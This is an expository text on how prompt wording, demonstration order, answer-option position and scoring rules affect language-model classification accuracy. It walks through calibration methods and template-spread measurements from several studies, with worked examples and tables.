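When a biased prompt gives poor accuracy, the model has often still separated the two classes well. Zhao and colleagues plotted the probability of "Positive" for 25 random reviews under one sentiment prompt. Many negative reviews scored above 0.5, so the model labeled them positive, but most positive reviews scored higher still. Raising the threshold for a positive label from 0.5 to 0.68 gave the same prompt 94 percent accuracy on the validation set.

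Choosing the larger of two rescaled probabilities is the same as using a cut-off of 0.5. That would be right if the model leaned neither way before reading the review, but GPT-3 usually did lean one way. The cut-off can be moved to correct for this, but finding the right value, 0.68 in this case, takes labelled reviews.

### Contextual calibration, step by step

Contextual calibration estimates a prompt's bias without additional labeled examples. The user replaces the review to be classified with text that has no content and keeps the rest of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues put "N/A" in place of the review, after the demonstrations "Subpar acting." and "Beautiful film." An unbiased prompt would give each answer a probability of 50 percent, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8 percent, leaving 38.2 percent for "Negative".

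The user then divides every later prediction by these two numbers:

score(y) = p(y | review) / p(y | "N/A")

Suppose a review gets 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative". These two numbers are invented.

score(positive) = 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97

score(negative) = 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05

The correction changes the prediction from positive to negative, because the model gave "Positive" a probability slightly above 0.5 for the review but a higher one for "N/A". A review with exactly 0.618 for "Positive" would score 1 for both classes, so with two classes the method moves the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.618. With 14 topics, each topic gets its own divisor, which is large for a word like "book" that the model gives a high probability even without any input.

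Zhao and colleagues write the correction in a more general form, q = softmax(Wp + b), where p is the list of rescaled probabilities, W is a matrix with 1/p(y | "N/A") on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and b is zero. The softmax function turns the scores back into probabilities without changing which one is largest. In their experiments, they averaged the probabilities from the inputs "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string. Measuring these probabilities adds a few model calls per prompt, not per review, but the user has to repeat it after any change to the template, the demonstrations or their order.

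The name "contextual calibration" is a little misleading, because in machine learning a calibrated model is usually one whose confidence matches its accuracy. Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, gives the example of a medical system that predicts a 70 percent chance of a disease and is right about 70 percent of the time. Contextual calibration corrects a model's bias towards some answers, but it doesn't ensure that answers scored 0.7 will be right 70 percent of the time.

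### How much it helped, and when it failed

The table gives average accuracy in percent before and after calibration, over five random sets of demonstrations.

| Task and model | No demonstrations | One | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2), 2.7 billion parameters | 57.2 → 71.4 | 67.3 → 79.1 | 59.1 → 79.9 | 54.0 → 82.0 |
| Film reviews (SST-2), 175 billion | 71.6 → 75.8 | 93.3 → 94.7 | 93.6 → 94.3 | 95.6 → 95.3 |
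| News topics (AG News), 175 billion | 43.9 → 73.9 | 62.1 → 77.1 | 61.0 → 85.9 | 79.1 → 84.3 |
| 14 topics (DBPedia), 175 billion | 22.0 → 59.7 | 79.3 → 85.3 | 84.6 → 86.9 | 82.3 → 86.9 |
| Entailment (RTE), 175 billion | 57.8 → 57.8 | 62.9 → 62.8 | 58.7 → 60.4 | 66.2 → 65.5 |

Calibration helped most where the model could do the task but strongly favoured some answers. It helped little on film reviews, where the large model was already 95 percent accurate. It also did almost nothing on entailment, where GPT-3 was not much better than guessing, because moving a cut-off can't separate classes that the model hasn't separated. Calibration sometimes lowered accuracy, but by at most 2.4 points in the GPT-3 results. That loss came on extracting departure dates from questions about flights, when the prompt had one demonstration. On news topics, calibration came close to the accuracy that the researchers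 got by fitting the weights to labelled data.

The result also depends on which empty input the user picks, so a little guesswork remains. On film reviews with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5 percent without calibration, 69.1 percent with "the" as the empty input, 74.2 percent with "N/A" and 79.4 percent with "the man." Two strings of random letters reached 79.3 and 78.4 percent. Every input improved accuracy, but a user could not have predicted that random letters would beat "N/A."

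Across 15 templates for film reviews, calibration raised the average and worst accuracy and narrowed the differences between templates. Zhao and colleagues say that it reduces the need to tune prompts but does not remove it.

Zhao, Nasukawa and colleagues at IBM (2023) tested the method on seven sentiment datasets, with no demonstrations, in *A Simple Yet Strong Domain-Agnostic De-bias Method for Zero-Shot Sentiment Classification*. With the template "It was [MASK]." and the label words "good", "ok" and "bad", it raised BERT's average score from 42.8 to 62.6 and that of the largest GPT-2 from 50.1 to 67.1. With the template "The sentiment is", it appears to have lowered RoBERTa's average from 66.8 to 63.5. But this drop is poor evidence against the method, because the paper reports identical calibrated RoBERTa scores for the two templates on all seven datasets, which looks like a copying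 error.

The IBM team's own method fits the weights to inputs whose sentiment is known, rather than to inputs with no sentiment. They took 300 common lines of film dialogue, such as "thank you so much", and labelled them automatically using lists of positive and negative words. RoBERTa reached averages of 73.1 and 70.7 with the two templates. For GPT-2 with "It was", their method scored 66.5, no better than the 67.1 from the empty input.

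### When several wordings compete for one answer

Dividing by a baseline can also correct a problem unrelated to demonstrations. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Given only the question, a model assigns much of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't among the options. "Whirlpool bath", a rarer phrase for nearly the same thing, gets little, so "puddle" can score highest among the options.

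Their correction compares how probable an answer is after the question with how probable it is in that kind of text generally:

score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | x_domain)

Here x is the full question and x_domain is a short string, usually the last words of the template, such as "? the answer is:" for the question about water. The researchers call the logarithm of this ratio domain conditional pointwise mutual information. In one example, GPT-3 has to choose why a bar closed, and it gives "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM". When each probability is divided by the phrase's probability after the single word "because", "it was 3 AM" scores higher, since the information that the bar closed makes that phrase much more likely.

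For a task with fixed label words, this is almost the same calculation as contextual calibration, except that the denominator comes from a short string instead of the whole prompt with an empty input. Holtzman's version also works when each question has its own options, where fixed class weights don't apply.

In tests without demonstrations on 16 test sets and eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the method was best or tied for best on 62.5 to 86.7 percent of the test sets, depending on the model. It raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on the science questions in OpenBookQA from 33.2 to 58.0 percent. On film reviews, it was about level with contextual calibration for the 2.7-billion-parameter model (72.3 versus 71.4 percent) but behind it for the largest model (71.4 versus 75.8 percent).

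The correction did badly on some tests. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, the largest GPT-3 scored 53.5 percent with the correction and 77.2 percent with the average log-probability per token. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the wrong endings in HellaSwag are strange, so the plain probability of an ending is useful evidence, and dividing by it removes that evidence. On the easier half of a school science test, the correction scored 63.3 percent, while choosing the most probable answer scored 73.5 percent.

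The gains make competing wordings look like a more certain cause than they are. Holtzman and colleagues checked this on COPA, a test of causes and effects, by reversing each question so that the model scored the same final sentence after each of the two options. Because the scored sentence is the same, no wordings can compete. If competition had been lowering the ordinary scores, removing it should have raised them. Scores rose by 4.0 points for the largest GPT-2 and by 1.0 for the GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, but fell from 85.2 to 83.6 percent for the largest GPT-3. Some of that fall may come from the less natural wording of the reversed questions.

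Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, showed how to calculate an upper limit on the effect of competition between synonyms. Suppose a model gives its first choice a probability of 0.55 and its second choice 0.35, leaving 0.10 for everything else it might have written. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of the second choice, its total would be only 0.45, and the first choice would still win. Competition can therefore change an answer only when the leftover probability is larger than the gap between the top two choices.

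Listing the options in the prompt is the easiest way to reduce the probability that goes to answers outside them. With listed options and two demonstrations, competition between wordings of the same answer could have affected at most 5 percent of the answers of instruction-tuned models on each of three datasets. Dividing by a baseline still helped when the prompt didn't show the options, but it generally lowered accuracy for models that did better with the options shown. Some base models, including a GPT-3 of about 6.7 billion parameters, did worse when the prompt listed the options. Most prompts for chat models now list the possible answers, so Holtzman's correction is much less useful, and the order of the list has become a source of bias.

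### Correcting from a batch of real inputs

Users usually have real inputs without labels, and these are a more natural way to measure a model than an empty input. In *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) use such inputs to set a weight for each class, adjusting the weights until the average predicted probabilities over a batch match the proportions the user expects. If half of the reviews should be positive and the model's average probability for "Positive" is 0.7, the weight of "Negative" goes up until both averages are 0.5. The paper also shows that the weight for a label word is roughly one divided by the word's average probability under the prompt. An empty input estimates the same quantity with less computation.

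They tested this on FLAN-T5, a Google model instruction-tuned on 1,836 tasks, using six templates and 25 pairs of label words for each two-class task. On film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, accuracy across these combinations averaged 78.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 14.0 points. Calibrating with an empty input raised the average to 89.1 percent. Adjusting the scores so that the classes came out in equal proportions across a batch raised it to 90.9 percent and cut the standard deviation to 1.6 points. Weights fitted to the true labels reached 91.2 percent. Much of the apparent difference between good and bad wordings was therefore a difference in bias, which a user could remove without labelled examples.

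On SNLI, an entailment task, the raw average was 45.2 percent and the matched average was 78.5 percent, but the standard deviation was still 9.3 points, so some wordings remained much better than others. FLAN-T5 had also seen similar tasks in training, as Liusie and colleagues acknowledge, and a model that had not may be less able to recover.

Matching proportions has a risk that using the empty input doesn't, because the user has to know the proportions. The method accepts any proportions, but if 90 percent of a shop's reviews are positive and the user assumes half, the correction will label many positive reviews as negative.

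### Choosing a better order

Whereas calibration adjusts the model's scores, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, change the order of the demonstrations in the prompt. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 and found that no order is good in general. On film reviews, one order gave 88.7 percent accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6 percent with the 0.8-billion-parameter one. The rankings of the 24 orders for the smallest and largest GPT-3 models had a correlation of only 0.05. Simple patterns, such as alternating positive and negative examples, didn't carry over between models either.

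Lu's group found that with most bad orders, the model gave nearly all inputs the same label, which agrees with the findings of Zhao and colleagues. When Lu's group applied contextual calibration to all the orders of two-demonstration prompts, accuracy rose but still varied widely between orders.

Their method looks for an order that avoids one-sided answers, and it needs no data beyond the demonstrations:

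1. Put the demonstrations in every possible order, which gives 24 prompts for four demonstrations.
2. Let the model continue each prompt, so that it writes new reviews in the same format.
3. Collect these invented reviews and throw away the labels the model gave them, since they may be wrong.
4. Classify all the invented reviews with each of the 24 prompts.
5. For each prompt, calculate how evenly its labels are distributed, using the entropy −Σ p(v) log p(v), where p(v) is the share of reviews that get label v.
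6. Keep the prompts with the highest entropy.

If a prompt leads the model to label 95 percent of the invented reviews positive, the entropy is 0.20. An equal split gives 0.69, the maximum for two classes. Lu and colleagues kept the four orders with the highest entropy out of 24. Over 11 classification tasks, this improved accuracy by 13 percent on average relative to using all the orders. For the GPT-2 model with 0.8 billion parameters, film-review accuracy rose from 74.5 to 84.8 percent. Choosing the four best orders with real labels would have given 88.9 percent. The method did not change the accuracy of the largest GPT-3, which was already 93.9 percent.

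High entropy alone is a weak sign of quality, because a prompt that assigned labels at random would get a perfect entropy score. The method works because prompts commonly fail by producing one-sided answers, and it suits tasks with roughly equal classes. On two entailment tasks, where the small models did no better than chance, it found no order that helped.

Four years later, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, measured the effect on newer models, namely GPT-5-nano (the smallest GPT-5) and open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek families. For each task, they tested ten sets of examples in ten random orders each. Accuracy varied with an average standard deviation of 2.0 points when only the order changed, and 2.3 points when the set changed but the order stayed fixed. For GPT-5-nano, the figures were 2.3 for order and 2.0 for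 the choice of examples.

Order therefore still mattered about as much as the choice of demonstrations, as Zhao and colleagues had found. Both mattered much less than in 2021, when the small GPT-3 had a standard deviation of about 10 points on film reviews. The comparison is loose because the tasks and the number of demonstrations differ, and the largest OpenAI model that Li and colleagues tested was GPT-5-nano.

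They also chose an order directly by scoring up to 128 random orders on labelled development examples. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98 percent of the accuracy of the best order, and the results levelled off at about 250 development examples. A typical order is only a few points below the best one, so this is a modest gain. The best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another set. Someone with 250 labelled examples may well gain more by using them to compare instructions or demonstrations.

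A user can also avoid ordering the demonstrations. *Order Matters* (2024), an unrelated paper about models that process images as well as text, describes a method that splits a prompt with n demonstrations into n prompts with one demonstration each and runs them in parallel. Each prompt would be open to the majority bias that Zhao and colleagues saw with a single example, so the demonstrations need to cover the classes equally for the biases to cancel.

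### What instruction tuning left in place

In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) ran the broadest test of whether answer bias survived instruction tuning. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of five Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon models, with 7 to 40 billion parameters, on 279 classification tasks. They argue that accuracy is a poor measure of bias, because a correction can raise accuracy while leaving much of the bias in place, so they use two direct measures.

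One of them compares accuracy between classes. It is the standard deviation of the accuracies for the separate classes, divided by the overall accuracy. A model that gets 80 percent of positive reviews right and 20 percent of negative ones has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 30, which gives 0.6. The other measure looks at the model's average probabilities for the answers and adds up how far they are from equal:

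bias score = ½ Σ |p̂(y) − 1/|Y||

Here p̂(y) is the average probability of answer y and |Y| is the number of possible answers. A model can have a low bias score and still give the same answer every time. For example, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on every input always answers "yes", but its bias score is only 0.05.

With two demonstrations or none, every model had a class gap of at least 0.6, and base models had a gap of around 0.9. Eight demonstrations lowered the gap to around 0.4, and adding more hardly helped. Instruction tuning sharply reduced the class gap but often raised the bias score. Reif and Schwartz interpret this as a subtler form of bias, in which the tuned models were more confident about some classes than others.

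Demonstrations with unbalanced labels were less harmful than the experiments on GPT-3 would suggest. On two-class tasks with eight demonstrations, bias grew noticeably only when at least seven had the same label, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found a strong effect with three out of four. Eight examples chosen at random will usually be balanced enough to avoid this, though there is no reason not to balance them on purpose.

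Contextual calibration did poorly in this test. It gave the models little or no improvement in accuracy, and it made the answer bias of the instruction-tuned ones substantially worse. Reif and Schwartz suspect that strings like "N/A" are too unlike the carefully prepared inputs these models saw in instruction tuning, so the lean measured on them differs from the lean on real inputs. They compared two replacements:

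- Domain-context calibration, from earlier work by Fei and colleagues, uses random words from the task's own inputs as the empty input. It strings them together to the length of an average input, repeats this 20 times and averages the probabilities. It helped with few or no demonstrations and mostly failed for instruction-tuned models with eight or more.
- Leave-one-out calibration, their own method, uses the demonstrations. It takes one out of the prompt, has the model classify it with the help of the others, and repeats this for each one. It averages the resulting probabilities within each class and then across classes, and the user divides by the result as in contextual calibration.

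With 8 or 16 demonstrations, leave-one-out calibration beat the other two by a wide margin in accuracy and both measures of bias. It nearly matched training a small set of extra weights on 16 examples, which takes far more computation. But a considerable gap between classes remained on some tasks. Other methods need more data. One that Reif and Schwartz describe needs hundreds of labelled examples, and another uses the model's probabilities on the whole test set.

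Their results also suggest that people often mistake bias for poor ability. For the base Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, sets of demonstrations that gave lower accuracy also tended to give a larger gap between classes (correlation −0.74).

Current models show a bias similar to the preference for common words. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions, using Wikipedia data to measure how well known each option was. The models tended to choose popular options over less popular correct ones. The popularity scores had an average correlation of 0.70 with the models' own signs of familiarity. This looks like the old tendency to answer "America" when the right place is obscure. Rewording the template is unlikely to remove the bias, since it comes from what the model knows about the options.

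### Option letters and positions

A multiple-choice prompt lists the options, usually with the letters A to D. The model can favour a letter, perhaps because "A" is common in text, or a position, such as the last option it read. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes these two biases and reports a test that moved the correct answer to each of the four places in turn. Some models avoided D, while earlier work had found a preference for A. The test couldn't show whether the letter or the position caused this, because D was always last.

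Different models favour different answer positions. In *SCOPE* (2025), ChatGPT models, Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash most often chose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last. With five options, Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards the middle. A prompt writer therefore can't use one rule, such as putting the most likely answer in the middle, for every model. Models that judge other models' answers are also affected by order.

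A small model can have a strong preference for one answer letter, as an example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) shows. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, with heat, light, solar and electrical as the options. It answered A when A was heat, and still answered A when the researchers rotated the options so that A was electrical, solar and light in turn. Its answer was therefore correct only in the original order.

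The model's probabilities do contain information about the correct answer. In the three rotated orders, heat got 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and the option at A got the remaining 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68. Summed over these orders, heat has 1.20, light 0.68, and solar and electrical 0.56 each. Heat clearly has the highest total, although it didn't come first in any of the three orders. In a full rotation each option is at A once, so the preference for A gives them all a similar advantage and mostly cancels out.

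Some large models of 2026 have hardly any position preference left. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models only the answer options from 400 legal test items, without the questions, and put the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. Like the "N/A" input, this leaves little except a model's biases to determine its answer. GPT-5.6 had almost no position preference, Amazon's Nova Pro had a real one, and a Claude Sonnet model had the largest.

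*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested how demonstrations and reasoning change position bias on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When models answered directly, five demonstrations improved most of them but made the position bias worse for two Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.2. The correct answers in a set of demonstrations can be spread unevenly over the letters, which would be another form of majority label bias. The demonstrations had little effect on DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.2. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt greatly reduced the bias for almost all models. This is encouraging for reasoning models, though a prompt that asks for reasoning tests them only indirectly.

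### When the model's probabilities are hidden

Corrections that divide by a baseline need the probability of each answer, which some of the strongest models no longer return. Given "N/A" in place of a review, such a model replies with one word or a remark that there is no review, so the user has no baseline probability to divide by. The user can still change the prompt and ask again.

When a question lists answer options, one correction is to ask it several times with the options in different orders and take the most frequent answer. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that got 84 percent of 50 multiple-choice questions right but answered D 22 times, about twice as often as expected. The developers then asked each question with the option texts in the original order, in reverse and in a rotated order, keeping the letters in place. They took the majority answer, or the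 original answer if all three differed. Accuracy on development questions rose from 85.4 to 90.2 percent. Only two answers changed to produce this gain, so it shows that the procedure can work but is weak evidence of how much it usually adds. Counting the letters was more useful and took no further model calls, and it revealed a bias that the accuracy figure had not.

Voting is less effective than averaging probabilities. For the question about the radiator, Phi-3-mini answered heat, electrical, solar and light across the four option orders, so a vote ties, but heat has the highest summed probability. Voting helps when the model's bias toward a position is weak enough that the options' content sometimes determines the answer.

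Trying every order soon becomes impractical, since four options have 24 orders and five have 120. Rotating the list puts each option in each place once with only four or five calls. When even that is too many, reversing the list is a quicker check. In *Stance Drift* (2026), a study in which models answered survey questions on a scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement, reversing the scale changed a summary score only from 0.570 to 0.584, which suggests that order wasn't driving the result. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of reasoning models on the American law school admission test, describes a way to test a whole benchmark by shuffling the options, comparing each question's result before and after, and checking whether the model picks each letter about equally often.

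The film-review template for a current model has no lettered options, but its instruction still names either "positive" or "negative" first. A user can run a few hundred unlabelled reviews through both versions and compare the answers. If almost none change, the order has little effect on that model. If many do, the reviews that change are probably borderline, and the user can either add a sentence to the template that says how to treat them or send them to a person.

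A second check, based on an idea from Liusie and colleagues, is the share of positive answers in the same batch. If the model calls 70 percent of the reviews positive when about half should be, the prompt is biased toward positive answers, and the user can balance the demonstrations or change which one comes last. Asking the model for a rating from 0 to 100 would again give the user a cut-off to adjust, as Zhao and colleagues did with 0.68, but chat models may keep giving the same few round numbers, which would leave only a few places to set it.

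## Measuring how much a result depends on the template

Suppose a film-review template scores 91 percent on a set of labelled reviews. That figure belongs to one model with one wording, and another sensible wording might have scored 92 or 70. Anyone with a labelled set can find out in four steps:

1. Write several versions of the template that ask for the same thing, before seeing any scores. For film reviews, one version might put the instruction after the review, another might write "REVIEW:" for "Review:", and a third might name "negative" before "positive".
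2. Run every version on the same reviews, with the same model, demonstrations and settings.
3. Report the average, the best and the worst score, and the gap between the best and the worst, which researchers call the spread.
4. Keep the outputs and read the ones that the scoring rule marked wrong, starting with the worst template. Some will be wrong answers, and others will be right answers that the rule misread.

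For templates p₁ to pₙ, a dataset D and a score m, the definition is

spread = max m(pᵢ, D) − min m(pᵢ, D)

Adding templates can never shrink the spread, so the spread means little without the number of templates. It also includes noise. A template with a long-run accuracy of 80 percent has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 250) = 2.5 points on 250 reviews. Ten templates with this accuracy would show a gap of about 8 points between the best and the worst if their errors were unrelated. In practice, templates share many errors, which shrinks the gap, but a spread of 4 points on 250 reviews is still weak evidence that the wording matters.

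*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* compares three prompts on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. On 77 law school admission questions, the model scored 53.2, 59.7 and 70.1 percent, a statistically significant difference. On 1,037 questions from older tests, it scored 63.2, 61.7 and 62.7 percent with the same three prompts.

The spread also doesn't show how often templates disagree on individual items. Two templates that each get 90 of 100 reviews right may agree on every review, or they may miss different ones and disagree on 20. The flip rate, the share of items whose answer changes between templates, is 0% in the first case and 20% in the second.

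### FormatSpread

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) defined the spread in this way in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* and wrote a program, FormatSpread, to estimate it. They kept the words of each template and varied only punctuation, spacing, capitals and numbering style, which few people writing a prompt would expect to matter much.

The program treats a template as a series of fields. A field has a descriptor d, such as "Review", a separator s, such as a colon and a space, and a gap for text. A function f can change the capitals of the descriptor, so a field has the form

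f(d) s [text]

A string c, such as a line break or two vertical bars, joins the fields. The program can turn "Review: [text]" and "Sentiment: [text]" on two lines into "REVIEW - [text] || SENTIMENT - [text]". For lists of options, it can also switch between letters and Roman numerals, or between round and square brackets. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, so "Opinion: [text]" is not equivalent to "Review: [text]". A few rules exclude formats that nobody would write, such as one with a line break inside each field but none between the fields.

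Running every format on every item costs too much. With 320 formats and 2,500 test items, it would take 800,000 model calls. FormatSpread instead spends a fixed budget where it is most informative, using a method called Thompson sampling:

1. For each format, keep a count N of the items tried and a count S of the right answers.
2. Draw a random number for each format from a Beta distribution with parameters α + S and β + N − S, where α and β express what the user expects beforehand. The draw tends to land near the format's accuracy so far, and it varies more for formats with few items.
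3. Run the format with the highest draw on 20 new items and update its counts.
4. Repeat until half the budget is gone. Spend the other half in the same way on the format with the lowest draw, starting from the counts already collected.

In the first half of the search, most calls soon go to good formats, and in the second half, to bad ones. Formats with few trials are still tried occasionally. With 320 formats and 51,200 calls, this method's estimate came within 1 point of the true spread. Dividing the calls equally among the formats came within 4 points, and another well-known search rule came within 11.

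Sclar and colleagues applied this to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With only ten random formats per task, the median spread across models and numbers of demonstrations was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. A search over 320 formats found larger spreads for LLaMA-2-70B with one demonstration, with a median of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum 56.2, and the search cost less than 10 dollars per task on average. Larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning did not remove the spread.

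The largest differences come from tiny edits. On a task that sorts passages into four types of stereotype, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 percent. Random guessing would score about 25 percent, so 4.3 probably means the model gave most passages the same wrong label, a severe case of the answer bias that Zhao and colleagues described. On another task, putting "COMMENT:" and "ANSWER:" in lowercase raised accuracy from 61.4 to 71.4 percent.

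The researchers looked for rules that would predict a good format and found few. The separator and the numbering style made a clear difference on some tasks, while capitalization alone did not predict accuracy. They also tested chains of three formats, each one small edit away from the last. Accuracy rose or fell steadily along about a third of the chains, which is how often three random numbers would do the same. Improving a format by small steps is therefore unlikely to work.

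### Which model looks better

The choice of format can change which of two models scores higher. Sclar and colleagues took cases in which one model beat another by at least 2 points with one format, and calculated how often the loser won by at least 2 points with a different format. This happened in about 14 percent of cases for LLaMA-2-13B against LLaMA-2-70B, and also for LLaMA-2-7B against Falcon-7B. Both wins were statistically significant in 76 percent of the reversals for the first pair and 47 percent for the second, so noise doesn't explain all the reversals.

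Mizrahi and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, wrote large sets of paraphrased instructions for existing benchmarks and found that both scores and rankings could change greatly. According to the summary by Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, they call for evaluation with many prompts and propose reporting the best score, the average score and a measure that combines the two. Voronov and colleagues (2024) found that no format was consistently best across models. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which trained models with a single template, the best template for one model was also the best for another on only about 30 percent of datasets.

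The best score across templates estimates what a model can do for someone willing to tune the prompt, though picking the highest of many scores overstates it. The average score is closer to what a person gets from one reasonable prompt. Averaging a model's answers over many prompts can also improve them. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compared 58 prompts and six models on rating research quality. For some of the models, the average rating over all prompts agreed with the reference ratings better than the ratings from any single prompt did. The choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of prompt.

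A large change in rank often reflects only a small change in score. *MÖVE* (2026) tested 15 models on tasks from the German public sector with generic and more specific prompts. Individual models moved by up to 7 places in the overall ranking, but the typical change in a model's overall score was 0.034, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. The models in the middle had nearly equal scores, so a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move one past several others.

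### Wrong answers and misread answers

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to the template comes from the scoring. They tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each benchmark. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three were closed models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The templates, which GPT-4o wrote by paraphrasing the original prompts, differed in wording, option labels and how they asked for the answer.

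The team scored the outputs in two ways. The first was each benchmark's usual rule, which compared the probabilities of the options for multiple-choice questions and extracted the answer from the text for open questions. The second was an AI judge, another language model that is given the question, the right answer and the response, and classifies the response as correct or incorrect. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's scores under the usual rule ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, it averaged 90.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

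Rankings also became steadier. On the same benchmark, the average rank correlation between the four open models' rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so even with the judge, the order of the four models depended heavily on the template.

A program that checks answers can also make scores more stable. On the MATH benchmark, one that could simplify expressions and recognise when two were equal gave scores about as stable as the AI judge's.

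Gemma-2 scored poorly under some templates when its answers were judged by comparing the probabilities of the option labels, because those probabilities were a poor guide to what the model would have written. Misread text can't explain the low scores, since this method never uses the written answer. The 25 percent is a measurement error for someone who reads the written answers, but it is the accuracy someone would get by classifying with probabilities, as in the worked example with "great" and "terrible".

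*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) gives a more recent example of the fourth step, reading the outputs. It tested small open models on ARC-Challenge. With four ordinary prompts, five main models averaged 79.6 percent. A fifth prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, appeared to cut this to 14.2 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Almost all of the drop came from the scoring rule, which accepted an output only if it, or its last line, began with the right letter. The outputs began with words like "Let" or "First". Searching the same outputs for phrases such as "the correct answer is" raised the average to 75.5 percent. Having each model finish its own reasoning with a single letter instead raised it to 80.8 percent.

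### Stable averages, unstable answers

Hua and colleagues also had people check whether the answers were right. For each benchmark, they took one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates, which made 600 answers. The table gives the share of questions for which people judged all 12 answers right or all 12 wrong.

| Benchmark | Model | Same verdict for all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
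| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| All six together | | 73% |

They conclude from these figures that templates have minimal impact on correctness. But on 27 percent of all the questions, and on 48 percent of the hardest set, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. Human annotators judged the answers, so a rigid scoring rule can't be the cause. Random sampling is also an unlikely cause, because the team set the models to always choose the most probable token. If anything, the table understates the effect on questions that a model has some chance of getting right, because it counts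 a question as agreement when the model gets it wrong with all 12 templates.

Many answers can change between templates while accuracy has a standard deviation of only half a point, because gains and losses on single questions cancel almost completely in the average. Suppose that 14 percent of 1,000 questions are unstable, as on ARC-Challenge, and that each template gets each of those 140 right with a probability of one half, independently of the others. The number of right answers then varies between templates with a standard deviation of √(140 × ½ × ½), or about 6 questions, which is 0.6 points of accuracy, close to the measured 0.5.

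Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right. People who compare models on a large benchmark with a good scoring rule can worry much less about the template than the work of 2023 suggested, but a model's answer to a single question, such as whether a patient's record mentions a disease, may still depend on the wording.

### Film reviews on small models

Karmakar and Chatterjee also measured the spread on SST-2, the set of film reviews that Zhao and colleagues used. They ran ten instruction-tuned models on 500 reviews with four templates: a plain question, one with the instruction and labels before the review, one with three demonstrations, and one with no explicit instruction. The table shows the spread in percentage points, with ARC-Challenge for comparison.

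| Model | Parameters (billions) | Film reviews | School science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.1 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.6 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 | 20.2 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 27.0 | 9.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.0 | 29.6 | 17.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 | 39.8 | 5.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.0 | 45.6 | 37.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 | 50.0 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 7.0 | 91.6 | 56.8 |

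Model size did not predict the spread in this group. The spread was usually larger on the reviews, although judging a review is the easier task. Much of this difference came from the template that put the instruction first, which lowered accuracy on film reviews and news topics by 6 to 47 points for all five main models but had little effect on the two reasoning benchmarks. By contrast, Mao and colleagues found that position hardly mattered on single sentences, but they had first fine-tuned their model on labelled examples.

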